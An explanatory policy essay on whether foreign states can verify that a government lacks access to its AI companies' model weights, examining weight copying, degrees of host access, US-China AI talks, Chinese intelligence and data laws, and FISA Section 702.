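# Can a foreign state verify that a government has no access to its own AI companies' model weights?

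## Model weights, host governments and foreign verifiers

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a very long series of steps, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the multipliers. Training adjusts them little by little until the output is useful, and the developer then stores them in a file. Anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help.

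Private companies make most of the leading models, and every company answers to some government. The *host government* is the one with legal authority over the company or over the place where the company stores its weights. *Host access* means any way that government can use, run or copy the model, whether by law, by contract or in secret. A *foreign verifier* is another state, or an international body, that wants to confirm a claim about the company or its government, in this case that the host government does not have the weights. This is hard to confirm because the host government makes the claim and also controls the territory, the courts and the secrecy rules.

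### A file that fits on a portable drive

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. At two bytes, also a common choice, they take up two terabytes; at half a byte, they take up 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect these files, the American research organisation RAND put frontier models (the most capable of their time) in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow. Ordinary shops sell portable drives of that capacity, and copying a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes.

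People have already openly carried model weights by hand. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in May 2025. According to a passage from the article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the representative came with armed security, and the weights of OpenAI's o3 model were in locked metal briefcases.

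A copy of a weights file is identical to the original, and making it leaves the original in place. This is the main way weights differ from the materials that arms inspectors are used to. A careful inventory can show that enriched uranium has been removed from a store, but it can't show that weights have been copied, because nothing is missing. Copying may leave traces in server logs, door records or camera footage, but the company keeps those records, and its government may be able to access them too.

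The file is also expensive to produce but cheap to use, so a copy is worth having. In figures that are now two years old, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To run the model, a holder of the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure of the calculations that use the weights. RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

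RAND reasoned that a file of several terabytes is harder to move unnoticed than a short document, so a company can protect its model weights by watching for large outgoing transfers. Such monitoring helps against an intruder who has to copy the file out through the company's network, but much less against a government agency that arrives with a drive and a signed order. It doesn't help a foreign state unless that state can see the monitoring.

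Weights are a definite object that a treaty could name. The know-how behind a model is harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that techniques and design ideas are spread over source code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. A promise about weights would not cover any of this know-how. It would be easier to check than a promise that did, but still very hard.

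### Three degrees of host access

The mildest degree is *service access*, in which officials use the model through the company's product, as other customers do. The weights stay on machines that the company or its cloud provider runs, and the company can normally log requests, refuse some of them and end the arrangement. Sandia National Laboratories, another of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, has something close to this. According to its *SandiaAI chat*, the laboratory set up a separate instance in its own part of Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, rather than simply buying a corporate ChatGPT licence. Employees can use it to ask sensitive but unclassified questions.

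An *installed copy* is a copy of the model that runs on government machines. The briefcases at Los Alamos led to one. OpenAI had announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that three weapons laboratories share. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, for work that would include the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. A developer presumably sees far less of what users do on such a network than on its own servers.

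The highest degree of access is a *transferable file*, meaning weights that the government can alter and pass on as it likes. Its engineers can retrain the model on their own data and remove its refusals. Its agencies can give copies to one another, or to an ally, without the developer knowing. The Los Alamos announcement is not evidence that the US government holds o3 in this form, because it does not specify who may read, change or copy the file on Venado.

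However, an installed copy can be turned into a transferable file fairly easily. A machine must load a model's weights into memory to run it, and whoever has complete control of the machine can ordinarily read its memory. The obstacles are a contract, special hardware, or the habits of the people in charge. A foreign verifier who learns of an installed copy therefore can't tell from that alone whether the host government has free use of the weights.

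The useful promise would be that a government holds no copy of the model weights. No state could sensibly promise that its officials never use a commercial AI service, and a rival would gain little from such a promise. The public record already shows that the US government had an installed copy of one American model, o3, in 2025, with OpenAI's help. Both parties announced that arrangement. Cases in which nobody has announced anything are harder to verify.

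### How host access differs from theft

Most writing on the security of model weights is about theft. RAND's study, for instance, covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights by attackers up to and including well-resourced states, and recommends measures that AI companies can take themselves. Its threat model is an outsider trying to obtain weights that the company wants to protect.

A company that suffers that sort of theft has lost something valuable and has reason to call the police. Its home state's national security agencies also have a strong motive to find the culprit. A foreign government might learn of the theft from the investigation or the press.

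When a host government has access to a company's weights, the sources that would normally reveal a theft may all fail together. The access may be lawful, so there is no crime to report. The company may assist, willingly or under an order, and may be required to keep it secret. The state that would investigate a loss is the one that received the weights. A security certificate would not rule this out, because a company could meet the strictest standard against intruders and still hand over its weights to an official with the right paperwork.

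Strong security may even involve the host government more closely in an AI company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that protecting a company's technical insights from highly capable states could require isolated facilities and intensive staff vetting, and that some of these measures might need government support. Much the same would probably hold for weights. A rival state could then face a trade-off, because the government help that keeps its own spies out of a facility would also bring the host government's people into it.

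An intelligence service might also secretly copy the weights of a company on its own soil. The company's managers would then sincerely but wrongly deny that the government had them.

### Why a rival state would care

Military use is the most obvious concern. According to Keating, Los Alamos moved Venado to a secure network for weapons research. A rival may not care much whether the model helps physicists maintain old warheads, but it will care what a later, more capable model could do in cyber operations or weapons design.

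Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor for abuse. RAND considered it entirely feasible for someone with the weights to use a model without restrictions or monitoring. If a government did this, a rival that studied only the public product would see a more restricted system than the one the government was using.

Each additional copy of the weights also adds a risk of theft or leakage. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irretrievably. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A state that fully trusted its rival's intentions might still doubt that all of the rival's agencies could keep the weights safe from third parties.

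Two states in an AI race might agree to slow down, and one might then secretly let its military use a model that its leading company has never released. The other state would hold back without knowing that it had fallen behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this fear of one-sided restraint as a reason why states may refuse to limit their own AI work without verification.

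### State A, state B and one company

Suppose state A's leading AI company has trained a model that alarms state B. The two states sign an agreement with a *weight-security obligation*, a promise to keep the weights of their most capable models from unauthorised parties. State A declares that its company's weights are secure, and state B has to decide whether A's own intelligence service has them.

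A's declaration would fit three situations. The service may have no copy, in which case A is telling the truth. It may have obtained a copy under a legal order that forbids the company to mention it. Or it may have taken a copy covertly, without the knowledge of the company or the diplomats who negotiated the agreement. In each case, B hears the same declaration from A's foreign ministry and probably the same assurance from the company. If B's inspectors visit the data centre, they may also see the same locked racks and tidy logs.

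The wording of the promise also matters. A's lawyers could argue that an intelligence service acting under A's own statutes is an authorised party. On that reading, A could hold the file and still sincerely declare that it had kept its promise. An agreement meant to exclude the host government would have to name that government and specify which of the three degrees of access it prohibits.

B could believe a false declaration and restrain itself while A's agencies use the model, or disbelieve a true one and abandon an agreement that A was honouring. The second error should worry A too, because an honest government without the weights has no obvious way to prove that it lacks them. The problem is the same whichever real states A and B represent. B has its own companies and intelligence services, so A has every reason to ask B the same question.

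B needs verification, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe as a means of giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations". They assume that well-resourced states will try to defeat the checks, and Baker and colleagues likewise ask for methods that work against states determined to conceal non-compliance. An audit that would uncover a copy of the weights only if A cooperated in good faith does not meet this standard.

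An illicit copy of the weights is harder for B to detect than a very large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for months, draws a great deal of power and needs buildings to house it. The copy is small enough to keep in a drawer, and the same file exists legitimately a short distance away. A's agencies would be more conspicuous if they ran the model at scale, since that takes chips and electricity. But a small group of analysts needs far less hardware than millions of customers do, and a government has plenty of computers that it can say are for other work.

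### What the United States and China have agreed

The question is urgent mostly because of the AI rivalry between the United States and China. As of late November 2026, no announced agreement between them imposed an obligation to secure model weights.

In September, after President Trump received President Xi in Washington, the two governments had announced more modest measures, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes from both governments' statements. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the text from China's State Council, its cabinet, uses the usual term. Neither quoted passage mentions model weights. Both this article and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*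 (Berkowitz, 2026) report that the dialogue was to meet by November.

Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out for the dialogue beforehand: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up the direct channel for serious incidents. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America. The newest understanding therefore rests on Bessent's account, and it concerns the use of AI by armed forces, not custody of model weights.

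In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could accommodate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, thought that even incident notification would take preparation, because each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other.

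## What Chinese law lets the state demand from an AI company

China's main security statutes give state agencies broad powers over information, premises and networks. They do not mention model weights, but they all apply to AI companies in China. The best known is the National Intelligence Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed in June 2017 and amended in 2018.

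### The National Intelligence Law, article by article

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" and to protect any intelligence secrets they know of. The quoted wording comes from *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), an article on the legal website Lawfare by Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security policy.

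The law covers the intelligence arms of the state security organs, the police and the military, but does not name specific agencies. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, an analysis published by Canada's intelligence service, points out that military intelligence answers only to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A civilian ministry could therefore assure a foreign verifier in good faith that no agency held a company's weights, without knowing whether the military had them.

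Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 10 lets intelligence agencies use the "necessary" means to do their work, at home and abroad.

Article 14 gives agencies doing lawful intelligence work the power to invoke the general duty. In the Canadian translation, they may "request relevant organs, organisations, and citizens provide necessary support, assistance, and cooperation". Tanner translates the verb, *yaoqiu*, as "demand". It can mean either, and the choice makes little difference when an intelligence officer is speaking to a company.

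Articles 16 and 17 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) let officers with the right credentials enter restricted areas, question people, and "read or collect relevant files, materials or items". Officers may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment there. They must afterwards return what they took, pay for its use and compensate for losses. These duties protect owners of physical property but do little for a company whose model weights are copied, since it still has the original file.

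An agency can bypass the company's management. Article 12 lets it form cooperative relationships with individuals, who could include an engineer with access to the servers. Article 15 lets it use "technical reconnaissance", in effect covert surveillance, after strict approval procedures.

Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces discipline at work, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work.

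### Two readings of Article 7

Commentators disagree about whether Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges people to help with spying or merely restates a civic duty. Tanner takes the first view. He argues that the law moves from the "defense" of the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law, which obliged people to help stop foreign spies, to "offense", because it obliges them to help with China's own intelligence gathering. He adds that the law never defines "intelligence", and that Article 2 ties intelligence work to a concept of national security broad enough to cover almost any economic or social question.

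Article 7 imposes a duty to help the intelligence agencies with their work, and no article orders a company to steal anything. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, a 2024 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, goes further than the text supports when it describes Article 7 as an announcement that the Communist Party would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets.

Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, a site that publishes English versions of Chinese laws, took the opposite view in 2024 in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*. He thought it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, the penalties apply only to obstruction, and the phrase "in accordance with law" may mean that other statutes apply, such as the one on personal information. Daum thought the law's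 purpose was clearest in Article 11, which directs the agencies to collect intelligence about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China, so that they can prevent or punish it. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued similarly in the *Financial Times* that intelligence work under the law has to be defensive.

Daum's argument seems stronger on Article 7 alone, because the article reads like the declarations of civic duty in other Chinese security laws and carries no penalty. But Tanner can reply that the law doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help. Article 14 also goes beyond declaring a duty, since it lets an officer make a specific demand of a specific company.

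The dispute over offence and defence matters less for model weights than it first appears. Even if Daum is right that intelligence work under this law means finding out about foreign-backed threats, an agency might want a model as a tool for that work, perhaps to sift intercepted messages, though the weights themselves contain no information about such threats. "Necessary support" is a natural description of supplying a tool.

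The phrase "in accordance with law" helps a company only if some other law forbids the handover. Such a law exists for customers' personal data, at least on paper. Weights are mainly trade secrets, and Article 19 of the Intelligence Law prohibits officers from disclosing trade secrets they learn but not from learning them.

Much of the debate has concerned telecoms equipment, and in particular whether the law applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad. In May 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which held that the company's subsidiaries and employees outside China were not subject to the law's territorial jurisdiction. The Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that overseas subsidiaries could be subject to it, though it was working from an English text and principles of international law. Carlsson (2025) agrees in *Kinas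 underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National Knowledge Centre on China, that nothing in the statute rules this out, and notes that a Chinese parent can instruct its subsidiaries to cooperate. Storing a Chinese company's weights in a data centre in Singapore would therefore not put them out of the state's reach. Carlsson reads the law as also covering foreign companies' branches inside China, but not their foreign parents.

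The May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those required to help, but the final law lists only "organisations" and "citizens". Tanner sees the change as a concession the drafters had to make, while Carlsson thinks they chose the general word to cover every kind of organisation. Either way, an AI company is an organisation in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Refusing a demand

A Chinese company would have little legal basis for challenging a demand for its weights in court. Tanner found no provision for declining a request, suspending an improper one or suing over it. Article 27 gives individuals and organisations a right to report agencies that exceed their powers, but Tanner suspected that they might have to complain to the agencies themselves. China's Administrative Litigation Law, under which citizens sue officials, also excludes acts of state in fields such as national defence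 and foreign affairs, and a court could well treat an intelligence demand as an act of state.

Commentators who disagree about what the law means largely agree that a company would find it hard to refuse the state. Carlsson argues that the difficulty comes from basic power relations and custom, which existed long before 2017, rather than from the wording of the statute, since China's legal system is part of the party-state. The Canadian analysis likewise describes the law as giving official approval to long-standing practices, including compelling citizens to cooperate. Even Daum, who reads Article 7 narrowly, accepts that a company could hardly resist a direct request from the security services.

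Still, Chinese companies don't always do what officials ask. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had declined to give their consumer-loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Two years later, after a regulatory campaign against Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, one of Ant's lending services began sending such data to the central bank's credit system. Large companies can delay complying, at least with a financial regulator, but they would probably find an intelligence service much harder to put off.

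### The neighbouring statutes

The Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 2017, applies to "network operators", including anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. The Library of Congress reports in *China* (2026) that the first amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendments raised fines and added an article on state support for AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, considers that they left operators' obligations unchanged.

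Article 30 of China's amended Cybersecurity Law obliges operators to give police and national security agencies "technical support and assistance" in lawful work to safeguard national security or investigate crimes, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). Article 51 obliges them to cooperate with inspections. But Article 32 lets departments use information obtained through their cybersecurity duties only for cybersecurity, and Article 47 requires supervisors to keep trade secrets confidential.

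The Data Security Law of 2021 fits a weights file more closely. It defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form, which clearly includes weights. Article 35 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security organs need data for national security or a criminal investigation, provided the organs have gone through strict approval procedures. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, at most about $74,000, which is trivial next to the cost of training a leading model. Its managers would have more to fear from detention and the loss of official favour than from the fine.

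The Counter-Espionage Law applies when state security officers investigate spying. Its 2014 version required people to provide information and evidence truthfully, and they "may not refuse to do so" (translation by the legal website China Justice Observer, 2020). The 2023 revision keeps that duty, and under Article 41 internet and telecoms providers must also give investigators "necessary support and assistance" (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023).

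The revision also extended the definition of espionage from state secrets to any documents, data or materials related to national security interests. In NCSC (2023), the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned American companies that China's recent laws gave its government wider legal grounds to access data that US firms hold in China, and might compel the firms' local staff to help its intelligence work. The agency is an interested party, but its warning about access fits the text of the laws.

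The state could use these powers on an AI company that had done nothing wrong. If state security officers suspected that foreign spies had stolen a company's weights, they would have good grounds to examine its servers and take copies as evidence. The Chinese government could then obtain the weights through an investigation meant to protect them from a foreign state.

Of the Chinese laws relevant here, the rules on generative AI matter least for a secret model. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers whose services can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. Officials may ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and to give technical and data support. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, were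 putting batches of politically sensitive questions to companies' models and reviewing their training data, in at least one case at the company's offices. A regulator can do this without a copy of the weights. The measures cover only services offered to the public in China, so a model that a company keeps for internal research falls outside them.

### The 48-hour rule

One published Chinese rule compels the transfer of valuable technical information about vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. Any hacking unit can use knowledge of a flaw until the maker repairs it.

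In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security issued regulations on security flaws in network products, which took effect on 1 September. A company that learns of a flaw in one of its network products must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours, with details of the product, the affected versions and the flaw's technical characteristics. The regulations also restrict publishing flaws before a fix is available and prohibit passing undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Companies often need more than two days to write and distribute a fix, so the ministry can learn of flaws while users are still exposed to them.

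An early case concerned Log4j, a free logging program built into software worldwide. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in it and followed good security practice by reporting it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the program. Chinese media reported the following month that the industry ministry had suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

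Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced where the reports go next in *Sleight of Hand*, a study published in September 2023 by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Using public Chinese-language sources, including the databases' websites, they found that the industry ministry shares reported flaws with CNCERT, the national centre for responding to cyber incidents, which shares them with outside partners. One partner was the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Two others, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the security company Topsec, had past links to military hacking.

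The study is good evidence of who had access, but it does not trace a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack, and an intelligence service that receives such reports may use some of them for defence. Its most important lesson for a foreign verifier is that limits officials write for themselves may not keep information from an intelligence service. The Cybersecurity Law already contained the restriction to cybersecurity purposes, now in Article 32, when companies began filing the reports, yet the Ministry of State Security still received them. The ministry could argue that protecting networks is part of its job, and a foreign state could expect the same argument about a weights file.

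The analogy is limited because the vulnerability rule is a standing duty on a whole industry, published in advance, and each report is only a few pages long. No comparable published rule requires companies to deposit their weights with the state. If one existed, foreign states would at least know that the government was entitled to the weights.

### An unreleased weights file, step by step

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has just trained a model far better than any it has released, keeps the weights on rented servers in another province, and has told nobody outside the company. The generative AI rules do not yet apply, because the company offers no public service based on the model.

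An agency would first have to learn that the file exists. It could learn this from an employee, inspectors on a routine visit, or another ministry that had helped the company find computing power. Article 5 of the Intelligence Law requires all state organs to cooperate closely with the intelligence agencies.

The Chinese state would have several legal bases for obtaining a company's model weights. It could obtain them as data under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, ask for them as support under Article 14 of the Intelligence Law, or send officers to collect them under Article 16 of the same law. Some of these routes would require approval, but the approving officials would belong to the same state.

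If a developer keeps its weights on rented servers, a state agency can make its demand to the server operator instead. The server operator is a network operator with its own duty of technical assistance, and it may be able to copy the weights without the developer's knowledge. If the weights are encrypted in a way the server operator can't undo, the agency would have to go to the developer, or to someone there who holds a key.

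Besides the weights file, the agency would want the architecture and the code that runs the model, and perhaps an engineer for a few days to install it. The agency could base its request on Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, though a cautious lawyer might argue that "technical support" for an investigation does not include handing over a company's most valuable product.

The company might ask to see the approval, or offer officials an account on its own servers instead of a copy of the weights. The agency might accept, because the company would then maintain the system and pay for the chips. This seems quite likely if officials only want to use a good model, and the government could use the model but would not have its weights. An agency that wanted to retrain the model, or to hide its work from the company, would insist on the weights.

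Once an agency had the weights, the company would have to keep quiet about any intelligence secrets involved, and nothing in these laws would clearly stop the agency from passing its copy to another.

The company couldn't easily open its records to outsiders, either. Article 36 of the Data Security Law prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Treaty inspectors might not count as such bodies, but a company is unlikely to give them data without permission. Network operators must keep logs for at least six months, so evidence that a large amount of data was copied might survive for a while, but a foreign verifier could see those logs only with the Chinese government's consent.

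### Weights that a company publishes

Several leading Chinese developers publish weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, under a licence that allows modification and commercial use, and Alibaba has published many models in its Qwen series. Any government, including China's, can get a copy of these weights.

Publishing a model's weights removes part of the problem. A rival state can run the model on its own machines and measure what it can do, including after retraining to remove its refusals. That state need not worry that the Chinese military has secret access to those weights. An obligation to keep the weights secure can't sensibly apply either, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

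Governments can also get a model's weights without a legal order or theft if the company has published them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool for military intelligence tasks on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published.

The remaining worry is what a company hasn't published. There is always a gap between the end of training and release, when a government could use the model. Developers usually hold several versions of a model, including ones without safety training, and sometimes larger models that they used to train the published one. They can also change their minds about publishing. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, while it continued to publish smaller ones. A foreign state therefore can't infer from a stream of published models that the company has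 no better unpublished ones.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a Chinese agency compelling an AI company to hand over model weights. The nearest public claim comes from an unnamed senior American official, quoted by Reuters in June 2025, who alleged that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. That allegation does not involve compulsion, and DeepSeek's main models were already public. The vulnerability transfers came to light because the industry ministry had to tell thousands of companies where to send their reports. A demand to a single company would need no public notice, and the people who received it would be legally required to keep it secret.

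## What Section 702 and national security letters can reach

Foreign governments that worry about American access to data usually point to two powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) makes US communications and cloud companies help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. National security letters let the FBI demand certain customer records without a judge's approval. Congress wrote both to obtain information about a company's customers, so neither is well suited to obtaining a US company's own model weights. Section 702 is better suited to obtaining weights that a foreign company keeps on an American cloud service.

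### How Section 702 works

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that the executive branch had spied on Americans for their political views. For surveillance inside the United States, the government must generally show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. The Bush administration later complained that this took too much work when the target was a foreigner abroad whose messages merely passed through American companies. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 to remove the need for individual orders in such cases.

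The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes how surveillance under Section 702 is approved. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, write a certification containing their procedures for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and searching the collected material. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can order changes or approve the certification for up to a year.

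The agencies then choose the targets themselves, and no judge sees the individual names. A target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, and the purpose must be to acquire foreign intelligence. Agencies specify a target by an email address or phone number the person uses. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net.

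Next the government sends a directive to a provider. Section 702 requires the provider to give all "information, facilities, or assistance" necessary to accomplish the acquisition while protecting its secrecy. In the simplest case, the government supplies an email address and the provider returns the contents of the account. The government compensates the provider, and the law protects the provider from lawsuits by customers.

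A provider that objects to a directive can ask the surveillance court to change or cancel it. If a provider refuses to comply, as Yahoo did under a predecessor of the law, the government can ask the court to order it to comply, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

### Who counts as a provider

Section 702 applies only to an "electronic communication service provider", a term Congress widened in April 2024. The older categories, listed in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for this part of FISA, are telephone carriers, email and messaging services, "remote computing services" (companies that store or process data for the public), and any other communication service provider with access to communications. The 2024 amendment added any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications.

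Almost any business with a router or a server has access to such equipment, which is apparently why Congress exempted businesses that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants. Congress also added "custodians" to the officers, employees and agents of a provider who can receive a demand. A building manager with keys to a server room might count as a custodian.

The *New York Times* reported in April 2024 that the change grew out of a secret court case, which a data-centre company had won by arguing that it was not a provider under the old definition. The Justice Department told senators that it would use the new category only for the type of company in that case, but the description of that type is classified. The campaign group Restore the Fourth summarised the position in the title *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed But Remains Classified*. The published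 statute has kept the wide wording, so outsiders cannot see the limit that officials have placed on it.

A data-centre operator that rents space or machines to others very likely falls under the definition today, and so does an AI company with a public chatbot. The AI company stores and processes what its customers type, so it looks like a remote computing service even without the 2024 addition. A laboratory with no customers would be a harder case, but the leading American developers all sell access to their models.

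Being a provider only settles who has to help. What the government may collect depends on the rules about targets.

### A US company's own weights

To collect information under Section 702, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, needs a target. It could not target a San Francisco company to get the weights of an unreleased model. A corporation chartered in the United States normally counts as a "United States person", and the section forbids intentionally targeting US persons anywhere, or anyone known to be in the country.

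The agency might instead request the account of one of the company's foreign customers, such as a researcher in Berlin who uses its chatbot. It would get the prompts and replies but not the weights, because the weights are not messages to or from the researcher. Section 702 also forbids targeting someone abroad when the real purpose is to target a particular, known person in the United States.

The purpose requirement is another obstacle. "Foreign intelligence information" means information about matters such as attacks, terrorism, weapons proliferation, spying and, since 2024, the international drug trade, or information about a foreign power or territory that bears on US defence or foreign affairs. A language model contains many facts about foreign countries, which could support a strained argument that its weights qualify. But an agency would want the weights for the model's abilities,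 which the definition doesn't cover.

The government's best argument for obtaining the weights would probably rest on the duty of assistance. An agency that had collected thousands of foreign chats could ask the AI company to translate and sort them with its model, and then ask for the weights so it could do the same work on its own classified machines. The company could give what seems a strong answer, that the law covers only assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition, and that the acquisition is over once the agency has the chats.

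Agencies have persuaded the surveillance court to accept surprising readings of the law before. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the court had let the NSA collect the phone records of most Americans under a different part of FISA, on the theory that all the records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the statute had never permitted this. A foreign verifier who had studied only the published text in 2012 would have badly misjudged what the NSA was doing. Using Section 702 to obtain a US company's weights would take an even bolder reading, because the statute expressly forbids targeting American companies.

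Section 702 could bring such weights into government hands in one odd way. If a hacker abroad stole the file and stored it in an account with an American cloud company, the government could lawfully target the hacker and collect the file with the rest of the account. The rules on Americans' information would restrict what agencies did with it. No agency would plan to get weights this way, but because it could happen, an honest official might be unable to swear that the government holds no copy.

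### Foreign weights on an American cloud

Suppose a company in Paris trains a model on servers rented from an American cloud provider and leaves the weights there. The United States is then also a host government, and France is the state that might want assurance.

Most of the obstacles disappear. The company is foreign and located abroad, and FISA's definition of a "person" includes companies. The cloud provider is a remote computing service, which FISA's definition of an "electronic communication service provider" covered long before 2024. An agency would still have to show that a weights file is something Section 702 lets it collect, and that the file counts as foreign intelligence.

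The evidence on the first point is fairly good, though indirect. Federal law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include any transfer of data over a wire. The U.S. Code section that restricts what cloud providers may disclose protects the contents of communications that a customer sends for storage or processing, as well as contents "created by means of computer processing" of those communications. An uploaded weights file fits the first description, and a model trained in the cloud on uploaded data fits the second quite well. That section limits disclosure and does not define what Section 702 can collect, but it suggests how a court might view a stored file.

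What providers hand over also suggests that Section 702 covers stored files. NSA slides leaked by Snowden listed "stored data" and "file transfers" among the material the agency received from American internet companies. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, Apple's transparency report lists photos and device backups in its cloud among the content that a FISA court order can require. The article infers that Section 702 could reach the same material. A phone backup isn't a message to anyone, and it is hard to see why a weights file would be treated differently.

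Whether model weights count as foreign intelligence is more doubtful, and depends partly on who owns the model. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for FISA as a whole lists foreign governments and entities they direct and control as foreign powers. A model from a state laboratory, or one that a foreign army uses, would probably qualify as information about a foreign power that relates to US security, while a private firm's customer-service model probably would not. Most leading models fall between these cases because private companies make them and governments buy them. Collection would also have to fall under one of the subjects that the yearly certifications cover.

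A foreign company could make collection harder by renting servers through an American subsidiary. The subsidiary would normally be a US person, so the agencies could not target it under Section 702, although they might still target the parent company's staff abroad. The company could also encrypt the stored file and keep the key, but ordinary encryption gives less protection to a copy in use, because the servers must be able to read it. Moving the file to the American provider's data centre in Dublin might achieve little, because Section 702 depends on the target's location, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 extends US criminal warrants to data that American providers hold abroad.

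There appears to be no publicly known case of US agencies using Section 702 to take a foreign company's weights. The law would permit it in some circumstances, and the directive would be secret.

### The lapse of June 2026 and the fight over renewal

Congress had always given Section 702 an expiry date, and the law expired on 12 June 2026 without an extension. The House had rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218 the day before. Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was about to become acting Director of National Intelligence.

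Collection continues anyway because the law keeps existing orders, authorisations and directives in force until each one expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March, so the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the government can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. Providers also remain protected from lawsuits, and the court can still compel them to comply.

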